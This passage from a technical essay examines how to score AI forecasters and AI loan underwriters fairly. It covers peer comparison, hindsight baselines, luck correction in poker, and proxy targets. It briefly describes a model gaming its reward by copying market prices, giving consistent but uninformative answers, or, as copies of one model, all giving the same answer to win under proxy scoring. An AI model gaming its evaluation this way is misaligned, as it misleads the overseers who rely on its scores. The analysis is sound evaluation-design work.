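Forecasting benchmarks also compare forecasters on the same questions, because some questions are much harder than others. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. Murphy measured accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*). Murphy's agent scored 73.3 across two sets of questions, while xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5 but answered only the first set. On that set, Murphy's agent scored 71.9, which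 halved its lead to 1.4 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The index suits summaries better than training because, on a single question, it depends on the absolute error, which is smallest on average for a forecast of 0% or 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute first announced that the index was a proper scoring rule. It has since acknowledged that the index is not one, but says this does not affect its rankings.

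ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, also has to compare forecasters who share few questions or none. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe two ways of adjusting the Brier score for difficulty:

- For questions from prediction markets, the benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the same question. A forecaster who matches the price gets zero.
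- For questions generated from data series, it fits a *two-way fixed-effects model*. The model estimates a difficulty for each question and an accuracy for each forecaster, choosing values whose sums fit the scores as closely as possible.

Metaculus instead uses a *peer score*, which compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with the average of everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus likes that it can improve its own aggregate forecast without changing anyone's score, since peer scores don't depend on the aggregate. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus reports, rankings by the difficulty-adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores.

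These adjustments remove the advantage of answering easier questions, but they do not correct for a shock that makes the wrong forecast look best. Among the forecasters who always answered 1%, 2% or 6% for the careful book, the one who answered 6% had the best Brier score in a recession year. Subtracting the group's average from all three scores leaves their order unchanged, and GRPO's baseline has the same limitation. Comparing underwriters in the same year works because they chose different borrowers, and the better borrowers default less in every kind of year. Forecasters who answer identical questions are all scored against the same outcomes, so the shock determines whose forecast is closest.

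### Returns above the market

The equivalent adjustment for an investor is to subtract the market's return. *Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used this adjustment in a prototype language model for trading. The model's reward depended on a stock's return minus the market's over the same period. If a stock fell 4% while the market fell 10%, the model earned a reward for recommending a purchase, because the stock had beaten the market by six percentage points.

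The team abandoned the prototype because training was unstable, which they blamed on mixing rewards for layout with rewards for results. The final model's reward uses each stock's returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, without subtracting the market's return. It divides these returns by their recent volatility and combines them into one signal. The top 15% of signals are labeled "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", and so on down to "strong sell" for the lowest 3%.

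This procedure removes differences in volatility, but the reward still depends on the market's direction. It compares a stock's return with its returns on other dates, not with other stocks' returns on the same date. A general rally can therefore make most of the 14 assets in the training data "buys" at once. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that choosing large companies during the rising market of 2024 and 2025 biased the model towards buying.

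Subtracting the market's return would not have removed all of the market's influence either. A stock that moves twice as much as the market gains 20% when the market gains 10%, so it appears to beat the market by 10 percentage points. In a rising market, this reward would teach a model to buy the stocks most sensitive to market moves. A fuller adjustment would subtract twice the market's return for that stock. Studies make this kind of adjustment to separate AI traders' skill from their market exposure.

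### When judges have different exposure

Lenders can differ in the same way. Suppose a concentrated lender makes sound loans to hotels in one region, while a diversified lender makes slightly weaker loans across many industries. The concentrated lender's borrowers have a 2% default probability over the cycle and an asset correlation of 0.30. The diversified lender's borrowers have a 2.5% default probability over the cycle and an asset correlation of 0.05.

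| Kind of year | Concentrated lender's default rate | Diversified lender's default rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten good year | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Median year | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| One-in-twenty bad year | 8.4% | 5.1% |
| One-in-a-hundred bad year | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Average over the cycle | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The concentrated lender has fewer defaults on average and in about 85% of years, but many more in a crash. Comparing the two lenders in the same year does not correct for this, even on the probit scale, because the shock affects one loan book more than the other. A single year's results cannot show whether a lender did worse because its borrowers were weaker or because they were more exposed to the shock.

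Whether to count the exposure against the underwriter depends on who chose it. If head office assigned an underwriter to hotels, the fair comparison is with other underwriters who lend to hotels. If the underwriter chose them, the exposure was part of the judgment, and the overseer should assess it over all the years that could have followed. At the margins used earlier, the concentrated book earns about 0.5% of the money lent on average and the diversified one 0.2%. But if the lender's capital equals 5% of its loans, losses on the concentrated book would wipe out that capital in about one year in 44. The diversified book would lose 2.1% in a one-in-a-hundred year. A lender that cannot raise more capital in a crisis should probably prefer the diversified book, whether or not a crash has happened yet.

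With many years of data, an overseer could estimate how strongly each lender's results follow its peers' and subtract that effect. But this would also excuse lenders for exposure they chose. Holmström similarly argues that removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort investment and other important decisions, since an executive would no longer lose anything by betting too heavily on a high price.

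ForecastBench has a milder form of the same problem. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question is one point higher, the average forecaster's score is only about 0.67 points higher. The benchmark subtracts the full point, so an average forecaster gains by answering questions on which the market scores poorly. On a question where the market's score is 0.30 instead of 0.05, the adjusted score would be about 0.08 better. The effect is smaller among strong forecasters, and Dominus estimates that the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their expected score by only 0.0006.

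### When the peers are missing or wrong

Sometimes no suitable peer exists. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, so the benchmark compared them indirectly, through models that shared questions with each. The Forecasting Research Institute warned in July 2026 that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and announced a new superforecaster round for the autumn.

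A peer group can also change between periods. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, AI teams trailed professional forecasters by 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. The AI systems probably did not get worse. The confidence intervals overlap, and the questions and participants changed. FutureSearch, which enters an AI forecaster in such tournaments, points out that nobody can rerun an old season with a new prompt. A developer can instead enter an unchanged older version alongside each new one, so that both face the same events.

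Comparing judges with their peers can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every lender gradually loosens its standards. Each one still looks average, while the group's default rate in a median year rises from 1.3% to 2.9%. Careful lenders would have a rate at least that high in about one year in five, so the overseer may blame the economy. AI underwriters that share a base model or training data could easily drift together. Detecting the drift requires a reference from outside the group, such as a fixed standard for borrowers' debts and incomes.

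Relative evaluation can also encourage imitation. Suppose an underwriter declines the lax book's applicants while its peers approve an equal amount of careful and lax loans. For every $100 of careful loans, it earns about $0.50 less than its peers in a calm year and does $4.70 better in a recession. Declining those applicants is better by about $0.60 a year on average. But if the lender replaces any underwriter that trails its peers for three years in a row, this one has about an even chance of being replaced after its first three years. It could reduce that risk by copying its peers, but the lender would then earn less on average.

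Some AI forecasters stay very close to the market price when they can see it. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the displayed price would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index in August 2026, at least as high as 75% of the entries on the leaderboard. Copying is a sensible way to forecast if the price is accurate, but the score is then weak evidence of the model's own judgment, and any error in the price is also in the forecast.

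### Whether human overseers make the adjustment

Company boards often reward or punish executives for shocks that affected their whole industry. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes how researchers have tested whether executive pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that contracts leave out. In one such test, in 2001, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that chief executives' pay rose about as much with profits due to luck, such as a change in the oil price, as with profits in general. Better-governed companies paid less for luck, which suggests that weak oversight was part of the reason.

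Jenter and Kanaan (2015) found a similar pattern in dismissals, using 3,365 CEO changes between 1993 and 2009. A fall in industry performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the probability that a board would force out its CEO.

Companies may sometimes pay for luck deliberately. Holmström's point about oil executives gives one reason, and DeMarzo and Kaniel (2016) give another in *Relative Pay for Non-Relative Performance*. They show that if executives care about how their pay compares with their peers', relative evaluation increases the risk they perceive, so a company may have good reason not to filter out the shock completely. This argument does not apply to an AI underwriter unless its training has given it a similar concern.

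Dismissals might also rise in a downturn because boards learn more about their executives from it, just as a bad year separates the careful and lax underwriters more clearly. In that case, the extra dismissals should fall mainly on executives who did worse than their peers. A board that dismisses an executive for losses typical of the industry has not compared that executive with peers.

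## Separating luck from skill within one agent's record

Comparing underwriters with their peers does not help a lender that has only one underwriter, or whose underwriters all make the same mistake. The lender then has to separate luck from skill within a single underwriter's record. Reinforcement learning researchers treat this as part of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which of an agent's actions caused a reward.

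*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, a child who joins a soccer game with strangers. Alice plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be a strong player and scores the winning goal. A standard algorithm would make Alice more likely to repeat everything she did, because its baseline uses only what she knew before acting. She didn't know how good Megan was, so the baseline is an even chance of winning, and the victory counts in favour of her play.

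For the same reason, an ordinary baseline does not remove a recession's effect from the learning signal. Suppose an AI underwriter approves half of the applicants who resemble the careful book's borrowers. Every $100 it lends them earns $0.47 on average over the cycle, and a declined application earns nothing, so the baseline is about $0.24. In a recession year, the approved loans lose an average of $1.59 per $100, which is $1.83 below the baseline, even though the underwriter could not have known a recession was coming.

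### Baselines that use hindsight

Mesnard and colleagues let the baseline use later information that the action did not influence. A baseline that includes Megan's ability is already high, because a win was likely whatever Alice did, so her actions get little credit.

Let *X* be what the agent knew, *A* its action, *R* the reward and Φ the later information. The agent chooses the action with probability π(*A*|*X*), and ∇log π(*A*|*X*) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that action more likely. With a baseline *b*, the update is

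∇log π(*A*|*X*) · (*R* − *b*(*X*, Φ)).

Subtracting *b* does not bias the average update if *A* and Φ are independent given *X*. In other words, learning Φ must not help someone who already knows *X* to guess what the agent did. The proof takes two lines:

E[∇log π(*A*|*X*) · *b*(*X*, Φ)] = E[*b*(*X*, Φ) · E[∇log π(*A*|*X*) | *X*, Φ]]

E[∇log π(*A*|*X*) | *X*, Φ] = Σₐ π(*a*|*X*) ∇log π(*a*|*X*) = ∇Σₐ π(*a*|*X*) = ∇1 = 0.

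The second line needs the independence condition, because it uses π(*a*|*X*) as the action's probability even given Φ.

One of their tests is a game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third for a reward of 1 if it has the key. In each episode, the apples are either all worth 10 each or all worth 1 each, so a single draw sets all ten rewards. The table shows the advantage of taking or leaving the key, for an agent that collects every apple.

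| Baseline | Agent's choice | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Takes key, opens door | +46 | −44 |
| Ordinary | Leaves key | +45 | −45 |
| Hindsight | Takes key, opens door | +1 | +1 |
| Hindsight | Leaves key | 0 | 0 |

A standard algorithm needed about three billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time, while the hindsight method learned quickly and reliably. The hindsight method did not receive the value of the apples as an input. It trains one network to summarize the whole episode so that the summary predicts the total reward, and it penalizes the summary if a second network can use it to guess the action.

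Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, used a simpler version for cases where the outside influence is easy to record. In one task, an agent sends each arriving computing job to one of two servers. A burst of large jobs can make a good choice look bad, so their baseline depends on both the current state and the full sequence of jobs that arrived afterwards. It cut the variance of the updates by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in testing by 33%. In simulated robot tasks with disturbances such as random wind, rewards were 1.25 to 3 times as high.

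Mao and colleagues ran the agent several times on the same sequence of inputs to learn these baselines efficiently. This is easy in a simulator or with recorded job arrivals, but a lender that has recorded a recession still cannot rerun it with different approvals.

### When hindsight gives away the action

If the action influenced the later information, the baseline can cancel out credit or blame that belongs to the agent. Suppose a lender's baseline takes into account whether the loan was repaid, defaulted on or never made. The baseline then equals the reward exactly, at +$1.50, −$50 or zero, so every advantage is zero and the underwriter learns nothing, however bad its approvals are.

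Mesnard and colleagues call this "learned helplessness" and tested it with a task in which the agent should match its action to a number it sees. The reward includes random noise, and the agent later receives feedback that mixes the number, the action and the noise. Performance fell sharply when they weakened the penalty for letting the summary reveal the action. Even with the penalty, their method did worse than usual when there was very little noise, because the summary still revealed something about the action and the agent attributed part of its own effect to chance.

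When Φ reveals something about the action, multiplying the baseline by π(*A*|*X*)/P(*A*|*X*, Φ) removes the resulting bias, provided no action becomes impossible given Φ. However, these weights can increase the variance, and the correction requires an accurate estimate of P(*A*|*X*, Φ).

National unemployment is close to independent of a small lender's approvals. Local house prices may depend on a large mortgage lender's approvals, since loose lending can push prices up before they fall. Several small lenders running the same AI model could together have a similar effect. A baseline that treats a crash in those prices as an outside event would then remove the penalty for lending that helped cause it.

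### What hindsight leaves behind in a recession

Even a perfectly independent hindsight baseline does not fix training on a single bad year. In the recession, the hindsight baseline for the careful borrowers is half of −$1.59, or about −$0.80, so approvals get an average advantage of −$0.80 and declined applications get +$0.80. With the ordinary baseline, approvals got −$1.83 and declined applications got −$0.24. The gap between approving and declining is $1.59 in both cases, so the underwriter still learns to decline borrowers who are profitable over the cycle.

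This follows from the proof above, because the baseline's contribution averages to zero within each kind of year as well as over the whole cycle. Hindsight can make updates from the same year less noisy, but it doesn't change their average. Its effect is like adding more loans from that year, which can't replace data from more years. GRPO's baseline for forecasts already uses the outcome in this way and has the same limitation.

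The game with the apples is easier than lending in two ways. Its agent gets a new draw of the apples' value in every episode, and the key is worth 1 whatever the draw, whereas approving $100 of careful loans is worth +$0.99 in a calm year and −$1.59 in a recession.

In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) describe when a developer can remove outside influences from the reward. Their method assumes that the reward is the sum of an *exogenous* part, which depends only on conditions the agent cannot affect, and an *endogenous* part, which can also depend on its actions. They prove that the best policy for the endogenous part alone is also best for the full reward. When the developer doesn't know which conditions are exogenous, their algorithms search recorded data for the largest part of the environment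 whose next state is no easier to predict when the agent's actions are known. Subtracting that part's contribution to the reward made learning much faster in some of their experiments but not in others.

If a lender rewards an underwriter based on the whole company's profit, it should exclude losses on loans that other people made years ago, because those losses are exogenous to the underwriter's decisions. Losses on the underwriter's own approvals during a recession are not exogenous, because they depend on both the recession and the decision to approve.

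Removing the exogenous part of the reward can also increase the number of trials needed to evaluate a policy. Dietterich and colleagues show that removal reduces this number only if the variance of the exogenous part is greater than −2 times its covariance with the endogenous part. Suppose profits on the old loans have a standard deviation of 1, profits on the new loans have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.8. Total profit then has a variance of 1 + 4 − 3.2 = 1.8. Removing the old loans raises the variance to 4, because their profits partly offset the variation in profits on the new loans.

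### Splitting a return into skill and luck

To judge an approval over all the years that could have followed, an overseer has to compare the year that came with the alternatives. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck*, do this by treating chance as a second player, "nature", whose moves decide what happens after each of the agent's actions. A return is then the sum of

- the average return from the starting point,
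- the agent's advantage at each step, which is the expected return after its action minus the expected return before it (skill), and
- nature's advantage at each step, which is the expected return after the chance event minus the expected return before it (luck).

The table applies this to $100 lent to one of the lax underwriter's typical applicants, when the underwriter approves half of such applications.

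| | Calm year, loan repaid | Recession year, loan defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the decision | −$0.28 | −$0.28 |
| Skill: approving | −$0.28 | −$0.28 |
| Luck: the kind of year | +$1.03 | −$4.12 |
| Luck: this borrower | +$1.03 | −$45.32 |
| Profit | +$1.50 | −$50.00 |

Approving was the same small mistake in both cases, and a reward equal to the skill term would discourage it even in a calm year.

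But the skill term is correct only if the overseer knows the chance of each kind of year. Pan and Schölkopf require luck to average zero over everything that could have followed an action, weighted by how likely each result was. Those probabilities are usually unknown, so Pan and Schölkopf train a model of the environment to estimate them. They tested the method on simplified Atari games, where leaving out corrections such as the luck term sometimes led to worse policies. A game can supply as many transitions as the model needs. A model trained only on calm years would give recessions zero probability, and the skill term for approving the lax applicant would change from −$0.28 to about +$0.24.

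### Replaying the same luck with different actions

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, compare what happened with what would have happened under other actions. Their method needs a recorded run, a simulator and a baseline policy to supply alternative actions. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random subset of the actions in the run and replace them with alternatives.
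2. Simulate the altered run, reusing the recorded chance events wherever it matches the original.
3. Subtract the altered run's reward from the actual reward.
4. Combine the differences from many subsets into each action's *Shapley value*, its average contribution across all combinations of the other actions.

"Shared" noise here means noise common to the real run and the altered one, not to different cases. In one of the paper's examples, a coin flip adds 100 or 0 to the reward and the action adds 1 or 0. If each run has its own flip, estimating the action's effect with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20,000 pairs of runs, but if both runs in a pair use the same flip, one pair gives the effect exactly.

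They tested this in a 100-step task. The first action leads to one of two branches, one where the last action decides the reward and one where a coin flip does. Without added noise, several of the ten rival methods did as well or better. When noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, their method beat all ten, including the one by Mesnard and colleagues. In another task, only the first of 100 actions mattered, and the noise was ten times as large as that action's effect. Their method succeeded in every run, while a basic policy gradient method succeeded in about 58% of runs and PPO in 5%. It needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO but simulated each one twice, so it used half as much simulation in total.

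The same comparison for a loan, which replays the recession with the application declined, shows that approval cost $1.59 on average *in that recession*. It doesn't show whether approval was a good decision, because approval, unlike the action in the coin example, has different effects in different years. To judge that, an overseer would also have to replay the decision in calm years and weight the results by how likely each kind of year is. Li and colleagues also list the need for a simulator as a limitation, along with an assumption that rules out correlated noise. To use their method on a whole loan book, a developer would have to include the state of the economy in the simulation.

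### Why luck correction works in poker

Unlike lenders, poker researchers know the relevant probabilities. In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than nine big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. Professionals consider that margin huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a correction that can reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten.

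Suppose a player has bet everything with one card to come, and has an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The position is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60. Luck is the result minus this value. If the last card is bad, the player loses $100, and the luck is −$100 − $60 = −$160. If the card is good, the player wins $100, and the luck is $100 − $60 = +$40. Subtracting the luck from the result gives $60 in both cases.

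AIVAT makes this correction for every card. It also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known, and averages over the hidden cards that player could have held. The values come from an estimate of how good each position is, and Burch and colleagues prove that the corrected result is right on average even if that estimate is poor. Suppose the estimate is $50 for the good card and −$50 for the bad one, for an average of $30. The corrected results are then $80 and −$20, which still average $60 at the true odds. But if the correction used equal odds for the two cards, even correct values of $100 and −$100 would give a corrected result of zero every time, and playing more hands would not reveal the mistake.

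*PokerSkill* (2026) uses AIVAT to test language models at poker and estimates that 5,000 corrected hands were as informative as about 150,000 uncorrected ones. The correction can also change which player appears to be better. The poker program Pluribus lost money overall in its 10,000-hand experiment against professionals, but after correction with AIVAT, its results showed that it had played better than they did.

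Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, show how to abuse this. By tuning the position values on the Pluribus hands after the fact, they could make every player appear to win by about 20 times what poker players consider an immense margin, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Depending on the values they chose, the same hands gave overwhelming statistical evidence that Pluribus had won or that it had lost. The guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes the values before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm also cut the number of hands needed by up to a further 43% by giving less weight to hands with uncertain values, though this may introduce some bias.

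### Correcting a loan book for the economy

A lender can apply the poker correction by subtracting the default rate it would expect under actual economic conditions from the observed rate. Suppose both underwriters report a 2% default probability for their loans. The lender measures the state of the economy from data that its own lending barely affects, such as national unemployment or other lenders' results. It then uses the one-factor model to calculate that year's expected default rate for loans whose true default probability is 2%. The last two columns of the table show this expected rate with the correct asset correlation of 0.15 and with one that is too low.

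| Kind of year | Careful book | Lax book | Expected (0.15) | Expected (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten good year | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Median year | 1.3% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| One-in-twenty bad year | 6.2% | 11.4% | 6.2% | 4.2% |

With the correct correlation, the careful book matches its expected default rate every year and the lax book always exceeds it. With the low correlation, the model underestimates how strongly the economy affects defaults, so part of the shock remains in the score. The lax underwriter then passes in the good year, with a default rate of 0.7% against an expected 0.8%, and the careful one fails in the bad year by two percentage points.

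To correct profits instead of checking a reported probability, the lender also needs to know how often each kind of year occurs. It takes the expected profit for the kind of year that occurred, subtracts the average expected profit over all kinds of year, and then subtracts the result from the actual profit. The next table shows the lax book's profit per $100 lent in the earlier example with only calm and recession years.

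| Correction | Calm year | Recession year | Average over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$0.47 | −$4.68 | −$0.56 |
| Correct default rates and recession probability | −$0.56 | −$0.56 | −$0.56 |
| Default rates of the careful book | −$0.05 | −$2.62 | −$0.56 |
| Recession probability of 5% instead of 20% | +$0.21 | +$0.21 | +$0.21 |

Using the careful book's default rates is like using poor position values in poker. It removes half of the year-to-year swing and gives the right average over the cycle, but the lax book appears to almost break even in a calm year. Using the wrong recession probability is worse, because the lax book then looks profitable every year, and that steadiness would give an overseer false confidence.

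The lender has to estimate all of this from past defaults, even though long records contain few independent years. As Kim and Sandholm advise, it should also choose the model before the year's defaults come in. Otherwise, somebody could choose a correlation of 0.05 to justify keeping the lax underwriter after a good year or dismissing the careful one after a bad year.

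## Scoring against an estimated probability instead of one outcome

A lender with good records can estimate the default probability from past loans and score the forecast against that estimate, instead of correcting each result for luck afterwards. A forecast of 2% then gets the same score whether or not the borrower defaults.

### What the lender gains and risks

Let *t* be the estimate that replaces the outcome in the Brier score, so that a forecast *f* scores (*f* − *t*)². Suppose *t* misses the true probability *p* by *b* on average and has variance *v*. The expected scores are

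against the outcome: (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

against the estimate: (*f* − *p* − *b*)² + *v*.

For a loan from the careful book, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0196. If the lender calculates *t* from 1,000 past loans that defaulted or were repaid independently, *v* is only 0.00002. A forecast of 1% beats the correct forecast of 2% on 98% of single loans, but has only about a 10% chance of being closer to *t*.

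The drawback is the bias, *b*. It makes *p* + *b* the forecast that scores best, and further training against the same target does not correct this. Bias can come from grouping cases too coarsely. If the lender pools equal numbers of careful and lax borrowers, the estimate is 3% for everyone. A model that learns to answer 3% will decline them all, including the careful borrowers, who are profitable. Finer groups reduce this bias, but each contains fewer past loans, so *v* rises.

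An estimate contains no more information than the records behind it. Training on individual outcomes already pulls forecasts towards the group's default rate, so training on that rate favours the same forecast. The estimate makes each update less noisy and lets the lender use old records it could not turn into training questions. It also makes GRPO's division by the standard deviation harmless, because the spread of rewards no longer depends on whether the loan defaults.

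### Football win probabilities

*Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) tested this idea on American football. At each play, a language model estimated the probability that the team in possession would win the game. Betting odds provided an independent reference.

Rewarding each forecast according to who won the game did not work, for two reasons. The game's result was a noisy target that pulled the model towards whatever had happened. When the model reasoned in words before answering, training also made its reasoning incoherent.

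Singh and colleagues treated these problems separately. To reduce the noise, they replaced each game's result with the win rate in past games from the same state of play. If 70% of past teams in that position won, the target is 70% whether or not this team wins. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model answer without reasoning or applied a *gradient mask*, which excludes the reasoning from the update so that only the final probability is adjusted.

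With the new target and no written reasoning, a model with 7 billion parameters matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model that had no training on the task. Under ordinary training, the model's written reasoning stopped supporting its forecasts, and the mask prevented this. But the mask also prevents the reward from directly improving the reasoning, which would be a drawback for an underwriter that needs to learn which evidence to look for.

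Training improved calibration more than predictive skill. The general-purpose model and a simple table-based estimator had the same Brier score as the trained model. The market scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information that the others lacked. A target calculated from past games in the same state cannot teach a model to use information outside that state.

Outcome rewards do not always fail, however, as the gains that Turtel and colleagues achieved on real events show.

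Football is also an easier setting than lending because each season brings hundreds of new games with largely independent results, while a lender gets only one new year of the economy at a time. Plays within a game are still correlated because they share a result, and *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) uses simulations to show how hard it is to fit a model to such noisy and highly correlated data.

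In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), models learned to identify a hidden animal by asking questions, a game in which researchers could calculate the expected reward directly. One model's reward was the information it actually gained from the answer, and the other's was the average gain over all possible answers. The second model solved 43.3% of the games, compared with 34.0% for the first. On new subjects, it also did better with plants and countries but worse with celebrities (17.3% against 23.3%), so a less noisy reward did not guarantee better learning there.

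### Other targets

Many events have no long record of similar cases. Developers can score forecasts of these events against other targets, but each target gives the model a different way to score well without forecasting well.

| Target | What it measures | When it is available | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past rate in the same state | How often similar cases ended this way | Immediately | Ignore any evidence that does not define the state |
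| Market price at the forecast date | Traders' combined estimate | Immediately, if a market exists | Find the price and repeat it |
| Later price or crowd forecast | Opinion after more news | Before the outcome | Predict changes in opinion, including mistaken ones |
| Average of other forecasters (*proxy scoring*) | Closeness to the group's view | When the others have answered | Give the answer that the others will give |
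| Forecasts of a separate group (*reciprocal scoring*) | Ability to predict that group's view | When that group has answered | Learn the group's habits and biases |
| Logical consistency | Whether related answers fit together | Immediately | Give uninformative answers that fit together |

### Market prices

Lee and colleagues used a simulation to compare how well outcomes and market prices estimate the hidden probability. When there are few similar events, the price at the time of the question is likely to be closer than the outcome. When there are many, the average outcome is better, because the price also reflects traders' errors. For numbers in between, a later price can be more accurate than either, especially if traders were at first very unsure how an intermediate step would turn out. When no market exists, a model's own later forecast could serve as the target if it is accurate enough.

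Levy trained small models to match current prices on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42 on a logarithmic score against the market price, where higher is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. Levy got much worse results from training on outcomes.

But the score measures agreement with traders rather than accuracy about events. The comparison with outcome training is also unfair, because Levy kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation throughout, which biases training on outcomes but not on fixed prices.

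Levy later gave up price targets. In a 2026 follow-up post, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, Levy reports that training on prices produced fast gains on heavily traded questions but generalized poorly to others. Levy suspects that the model learned to find good forecasts online instead of reasoning, which does not work for questions that attract little commentary. After switching to real outcomes, Levy saw larger gains, and they had not levelled off. The new setup also had a larger model and better search tools, so the change of target may explain only part of the improvement.

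Training a model only to match prices doesn't reward it for beating them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend combining prices with outcomes, and describe how Halawi and others did so in 2024. If the price was 60%, a forecast counted as correct between 60% and 75% if the event happened, and between 45% and 60% if it did not. A forecast of exactly 60% was correct either way, so copying the price was the safest strategy. Adding a penalty for distance from the price to an ordinary outcome reward avoids that flaw, but still pulls forecasts towards the price, including any errors the traders made. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* lists thin trading and herding among the sources of such errors.

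### Scoring forecasters against each other

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) suggested scoring forecasts against a stand-in for the outcome, such as a combination of other people's forecasts. In data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, they found this competitive with ordinary proper scoring when there were few questions.

The method is accurate if the stand-in is right on average. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) reports that Witkowski and colleagues recommended using an *extremized* mean as the stand-in, which moves the average forecast away from 50%. This makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them. But copies of one AI model may all have the same evidence. If they correctly forecast 2%, squaring the odds, which is one way to extremize, would change the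 forecast to 0.04%.

Proxy scoring also discourages forecasters from using evidence that others have missed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that honest answers earn the most if everyone is truthful and considers the combined forecast better than their own. Suppose one underwriter finds good evidence that the chance of recession has risen from 20% to 60%, and correctly raises its forecast for the careful book from 2% to 4%. If its peers stay at 2%, it scores worse than they do even if the recession arrives. Several copies of one model could earn perfect scores by always giving the same answer, such as 0%.

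*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) corrects for bias in a stand-in for the outcome instead of requiring an unbiased one. It treats the stand-in as a noisy report of the outcome and adjusts the score so that, on average, it equals the score the real outcome would have given. After a recession, the adjusted score would therefore still include the recession's effect.

Reciprocal scoring, developed by Ezra Karger and colleagues, rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament on existential risks that also asked participants to predict each other's answers, because nobody could score the long-run forecasts for decades. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at predicting others' answers put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst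 fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

The best predictors may have understood the opposing arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do, which gives an advantage to anyone whose own estimate is close to the group's. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the lower estimates are right.

### Consistency checks

Consistency checks need neither an outcome nor other forecasters. Lee and colleagues report that Paleka and others tested language models against ten rules of probability. The negation rule, for example, requires the probabilities that a borrower will default and that the borrower will repay to add up to 100%.

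A check can also expose an underwriter that overlooks recessions. If it gives a 20% chance of recession and default probabilities of 6% in a recession and 1% otherwise, its overall forecast must be

0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%.

An answer of 1% would fail, but an underwriter that assigns recessions zero probability could answer 1% and pass. The models that Levy trained on outcomes would also pass the negation check, because they answered 50% to everything. Consistency can still improve accuracy. The winner of one Metaculus contest for AI systems improved its forecasts by having the model consider related possibilities alongside the question.

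### When the estimate misses the shock

An estimated probability protects a forecaster's score from a recession only if the estimate does not depend on whether the recession came. Suppose the lender re-estimates each loan's default probability halfway through the year, when everyone knows whether there is a recession. For the careful book, the new target is 1% in a calm year and 6% in a recession. Using this target instead of a single loan's outcome cuts the variance by 98%, from 0.0196 to 0.0004. The remaining 0.0004 comes from the shared shock, so averaging over more loans does not reduce it.

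A default rate from a single past year has the same problem, and several years may not be enough. With a 20% chance of recession each year, a lender has a 41% chance of seeing none in four years and an 11% chance of seeing none in ten. A lender with data only from calm years would estimate default probabilities of 1% for the careful book and 2% for the lax one. Both are below the break-even rate of 2.9%, so a model trained on these targets would approve everyone.

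Real bad years come in runs, so long calm periods are more likely than this. Palmer's comparison of subprime loans implies that a target based on loans made in 2003 and 2004 would have been about a third of the default rate on loans made in 2006 and 2007.

The lender could calculate separate rates for different economic conditions, as long as it uses only what was known at approval. But 40 years of records split evenly among four types of conditions leave ten years for each.

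Market prices can reflect traders' views about shocks that are missing from the records, but traders may share the forecaster's blind spot. Suppose they put the chance of recession at 5% when it is really 20%. Their estimate for the lax book is then

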